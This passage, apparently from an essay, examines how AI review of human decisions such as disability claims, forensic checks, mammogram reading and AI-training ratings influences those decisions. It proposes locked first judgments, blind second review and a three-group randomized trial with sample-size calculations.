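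Suppose the second judge grants the claim. The two judges then discuss it, as examiners do after a blind verification at the Houston laboratory, and the first judge notices the letter. If they still disagreed, a third judge would decide. The agency logs the change from refusal to grant and the reason for it, and keeps both versions of the decision. It should also ask for a reason when a judge keeps a disputed decision.

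The table shows where each step comes from and how well researchers have tested it with AI.

| Step | Forensic safeguard | Effect on the routes of influence | Main cost | Evidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the judgment, reasons and confidence | Linear sequential unmasking | Limits revision | A few minutes per case | Tested, with mixed results |
| Lock the record | Documented first analysis | Prevents hidden revision | Software that keeps every version | Argued for |
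| Run the AI without the judge's answer | Blind verification, applied to the AI | Blocks none, but keeps the check independent | The AI can't check the written reasons | Partly tested, in the trial by Everett and colleagues |
| Show the output only to a case manager | Case manager and hidden search rankings | Blocks direct revision, direct carry-over and appraisal | Judges get less feedback | Shadow mode tested in clinics, case manager only argued for |
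| Send disagreements to a blind second judge | Blind verification | Keeps selection from revealing either verdict | A second reading of each disputed file | Argued for, though tested when the second person can see the AI's output |
| Log changes and keep both versions | Documented changes | Exposes revision without preventing it | Paperwork, and embarrassment if managers read the log | Argued for |

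### What it costs to settle disagreements

The best evidence on the second reading comes from breast screening, where the people who settled disagreements could see the AI's marks. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from two London centres and replaced the second of two human readers with an AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration. The number of these cases rose from 891 to 2,158 at the first centre, which arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the second, which already arbitrated every proposed recall.

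Total reading time still fell by an estimated 36 to 44 percent because the AI had replaced a reader. A review of completed judgments does not replace a reader, so every arbitration would add work.

The arbitrators overruled the AI in 74 percent of the cases in which it had recommended recalling a woman without cancer. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it later, up to the next screening round. They often had good reason, since the AI had not correctly marked the cancer in 36 of the 84 cases where its location was known. Because the AI's marks were drawn on the images, Warren and colleagues could not hide them, so it remains unclear whether arbitrators who could not see them would have caught more of those cancers or recalled more healthy women.

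The threshold for raising a flag also greatly affects how much extra work the review creates. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a live AI check sent 1,345 cases, or 12.4 percent, for an additional human review. Readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. A simulated stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases and found 10 of the 11 cancers, so finding the remaining one took 449 more readings. That may be worthwhile when most readings take less than a minute. A disability file takes far longer to review, and an agency might prefer to spend the time on its backlog.

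Even laboratories that believe in blind checking rarely do it. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that Houston's managers chose one firearms case a month for blind verification. An agency with few spare judges could likewise send a second judge a random share of its disagreements, plus any where a mistake would be especially serious.

### Effects that a lock can't stop

Locking a judgment prevents AI output about the same case from changing it, but doesn't stop people from judging differently beforehand because they expect the AI to review their work.

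Just being told that an AI will review their work can change how people do it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus for the best captions. They told some that ChatGPT would grade their work and others that a graduate student would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) and spent less time on each. Their captions were also somewhat worse for a given length, whether people or a language model graded them.

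The experiment compared two kinds of grader, so it can't show how either group would have written without a grader. But it suggests that an agency can't assume an AI review will make people as careful as a human review would. Judges who expect software to read their decisions might write longer ones but put less thought into them.

People also learn what the software rewards. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) describes a program that scores police officers' language in body-camera recordings. Officers get points for "professionalism" when they use more than 25 words to explain something, and some told researchers that they were deliberately following the program's rules. A longer explanation may still be better for a driver who hears it, but a longer paragraph that earns a benefits decision a higher score may be no use to anyone.

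The lock also doesn't prevent carry-over from one case to the next. If a judge sees an AI correction on Monday and decides a similar claim on Tuesday, the lock preserves a judgment the AI has already influenced, as in Glickman and Sharot's experiments.

### Random checks, late feedback and staff appraisal

An agency can reduce the effect of anticipated review by checking only a random sample of decisions. In the earlier example, a check on every approval made staff want to be 58 percent sure before they approved a claim. If the agency checks one approval in ten and staff respond to the average risk, the figure falls to about 51 percent. Staff who dread a correction may respond more strongly, so the figure could fall less.

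Random checks also give an unbiased estimate of how often the software disagrees with staff, but most mistakes go uncorrected and each judge gets little feedback. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals has used random checks by human reviewers for years. *Quality review of mass adjudication* examined nearly 600,000 cases from a period when the board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of draft opinions for review. Reviewers told judges about legal errors before the opinions went out, yet the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The study concludes from internal records that the programme's design was probably the reason.

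People also learn little from a sample unless they study the errors in it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the board still checked a random sample every month but had not fully assessed why common errors occurred.

An agency could hold back the AI's feedback for three months, for example, to get a record of judgments made in that period without its influence. By the time the feedback arrives, a judge may have forgotten the case and repeated the mistake many times, though the locked reasons would make it easier to see what went wrong. The delay also only postpones carry-over, which can start once judges see the feedback.

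With pooled feedback, everyone learns about a pattern, for example that refusals often overlooked specialists' letters, but not whose decisions showed it. Radiologists do something similar, called peer learning. According to RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe*, a radiologist submits a case to a leader, who presents it anonymously if they think others could learn from it. The drawback of pooled feedback is that the judge who most needs the lesson may assume it's about somebody else.

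Whichever form it chooses, the agency should pass on only the disagreements in which a blind second judge reached the same answer as the AI. In the labelling example, the AI was right in just 31 percent of the 260 disagreements. If a second judge independently reviewed them all with 90 percent accuracy, they would agree with the AI in 90, and the AI would be right in 72 of those, or 80 percent. Staff would be shown 18 of the AI's mistakes instead of 180, but they would also miss 8 cases in which the AI was right and the second judge was wrong.

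Keeping the output out of staff appraisal matters partly because people who feel watched may reject good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, observed workers relied less on the AI, which lowered the accuracy of their final answers from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They also spent about 10 percent longer on their first answers without getting more of them right. The effect remained when workers knew that the evaluator had heard about their strong record. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found a similar fall of 2.7 points even though the observer's opinion didn't affect anyone's pay.

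The log of changes could have the same effect, because it shows how often each judge changed a judgment in response to the AI. An agency can avoid this by letting managers see the log for a disputed case and the totals for an office, but not a count for each judge. Managers then lose an easy way to notice someone who needs help, but they could look for such people through ordinary human checks, which staff may find easier to argue with. Accountability isn't always harmful. Lee and colleagues cite research by Lerner and Tetlock which found that it can reduce or amplify biases, depending on how people expect to have to justify their decisions.

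### A trial with three groups

To find out what a review does, an agency can randomly assign its judges to three groups:

- Judges in the first group have no review.
- Judges in the second know that an AI reviews their decisions, but see none of its output.
- Judges in the third know about the review and see the output in whatever form the agency plans to use.

The agency has to assign judges, rather than cases, to review or no review, because expecting a review and carrying over lessons from earlier ones affect everything a judge does. The veterans' board randomly selected draft opinions, which is a good way to measure how a review affects the opinions it covers. But if the prospect of a check made the judges more careful, they would have been more careful with every draft, and comparing selected with unselected drafts would not detect the change.

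Every judge records a first judgment, then looks at the case once more before the decision goes out. For the first group, the researchers run the AI on the locked files after the trial, so that they can count disagreements without reviewing anyone's work during it. These invented figures show the share of judgments with which the AI disagrees:

| | First judgment | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 45% | 44% |
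| Told of the review, shown nothing | 42% | 41% |
| Told and shown | 38% | 30% |

The effects come from subtraction:

- Anticipation is the difference between the first judgments of the first two groups: 42 − 45 = −3 points.
- Carry-over is the difference between the first judgments of the last two groups: 38 − 42 = −4 points.
- Revision is the change from first to final judgment in the third group, minus the change that a second look produces without any output: (30 − 38) − (41 − 42) = −7 points.

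The three add up to −14 points, which is the difference between the final judgments of the third group and the first (30 − 44). A study that measured only changes after a flag would have found the 8-point fall in the third group and missed nearly half of the total effect.

The carry-over figure may reflect more than learning, because judges who see flags every week may also take the threat of review more seriously than judges who never see one. The agency could separate the two effects by ending the review and telling the judges it has ended, much as Penda could have done by hiding its alerts again. The last two groups should judge similarly in the first days, before anyone has seen output. If they don't, chance or an error in the assignment is a more likely cause than the review.

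Judges in different groups will talk to each other, as the clinicians in Nairobi probably did. Assigning whole offices to one group or another would reduce this, but the agency would need more judges. The second group also has to believe that its review will happen, so the review must be real and someone must tell the judges honestly who will read the log. If the log reveals a serious error, a person outside the trial should be able to step in under a rule the agency sets beforehand.

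Judges may disagree with the AI less because they have learned to make the same mistakes, so the agency also needs a panel to decide a random sample of claims from each group without seeing any verdict. The agency can then compare how often the judges in each group reached the panel's answer.

### How many judges the trial needs

Suppose the AI would disagree with 45 percent of first judgments without a review, roughly the share of visits that started red in Nairobi, and the agency wants to be able to detect a fall to 40 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of cases per group is

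n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Here n is 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 cases.

That would be enough if every case had a different judge. But cases from the same judge resemble each other, because some judges disagree with the AI more than others do. If each judge decides m cases and the correlation between two cases from the same judge is ρ, the agency has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 cases per judge and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the trial needs about 3,030 cases per group. That requires 61 judges per group, or 183 in all.

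The correlation of 0.02 is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. This table gives the number of judges needed in each group:

| Correlation between a judge's cases | 50 cases per judge | 400 cases per judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 61 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 106 | 81 |
| 0.10 | 181 | 157 |

Running the trial for longer can't fully make up for having too few judges. Even with a correlation of 0.02 and unlimited cases, each group would need about 31 judges. Korom and colleagues had 57 and 49 clinicians in their two groups, with a median of about 400 visits each. A study of that size could detect a 5-point fall if the correlation were 0.02 but not if it were 0.05. An agency can estimate its own correlation from a few months in shadow mode. Adjusting for how often the AI disagreed with each judge during those months should also reduce the number of judges it needs.

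Detecting a smaller fall of 2.5 points would take about four times as many judges, or roughly 245 per group. Testing anticipation and carry-over separately also raises the risk of a false positive. If the agency halves the permitted false-positive rate for each test to compensate, it will need 74 judges per group instead of 61.

A trial of this size can't show that a review has no effect. With 61 judges per group, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 3.5 points either side of the result. Even if two groups had identical results, the review could still be changing about one judgment in 30. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out, so the agency should look at grants and refusals separately. Before the trial, it should decide how large an effect it could tolerate and recruit enough judges to rule out anything larger.

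### Ratings used to train or evaluate AI

The same procedure works for human ratings of an AI system's answers, such as choosing the better of two. The developer locks each rating, runs a checking model that hasn't seen it, and sends disagreements to another rater who knows neither choice. The checking model should not be the system under evaluation or a close relative, because raters who deferred to it would raise the system's own score. To measure how well people and the system agree without AI influence, the developer should use the locked first ratings from people who have received no feedback from an AI.

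Developers often judge raters by their accuracy, so appraisal is hard to avoid. If they measure accuracy as agreement with an AI, a rater who wants more work has a reason to guess the AI's answer. A safer measure would be accuracy on blind test items whose answers come from people who worked without AI.

Expecting an AI review can also damage the ratings before the review begins. In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, workers who expected an AI grader were nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, as measured mainly by how often they pasted in text. Some of those tools were probably language models. Even if a developer locks such an answer immediately, it may not be an independent human judgment.

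The three-group trial is easier to run with raters than with judges, because a rater can finish 400 short items in a few days. It would need only 35 raters per group if the correlation were 0.02. The developer can also include items with known answers, some of which the checking model gets wrong, and see whether raters in the third group start making the same mistakes.
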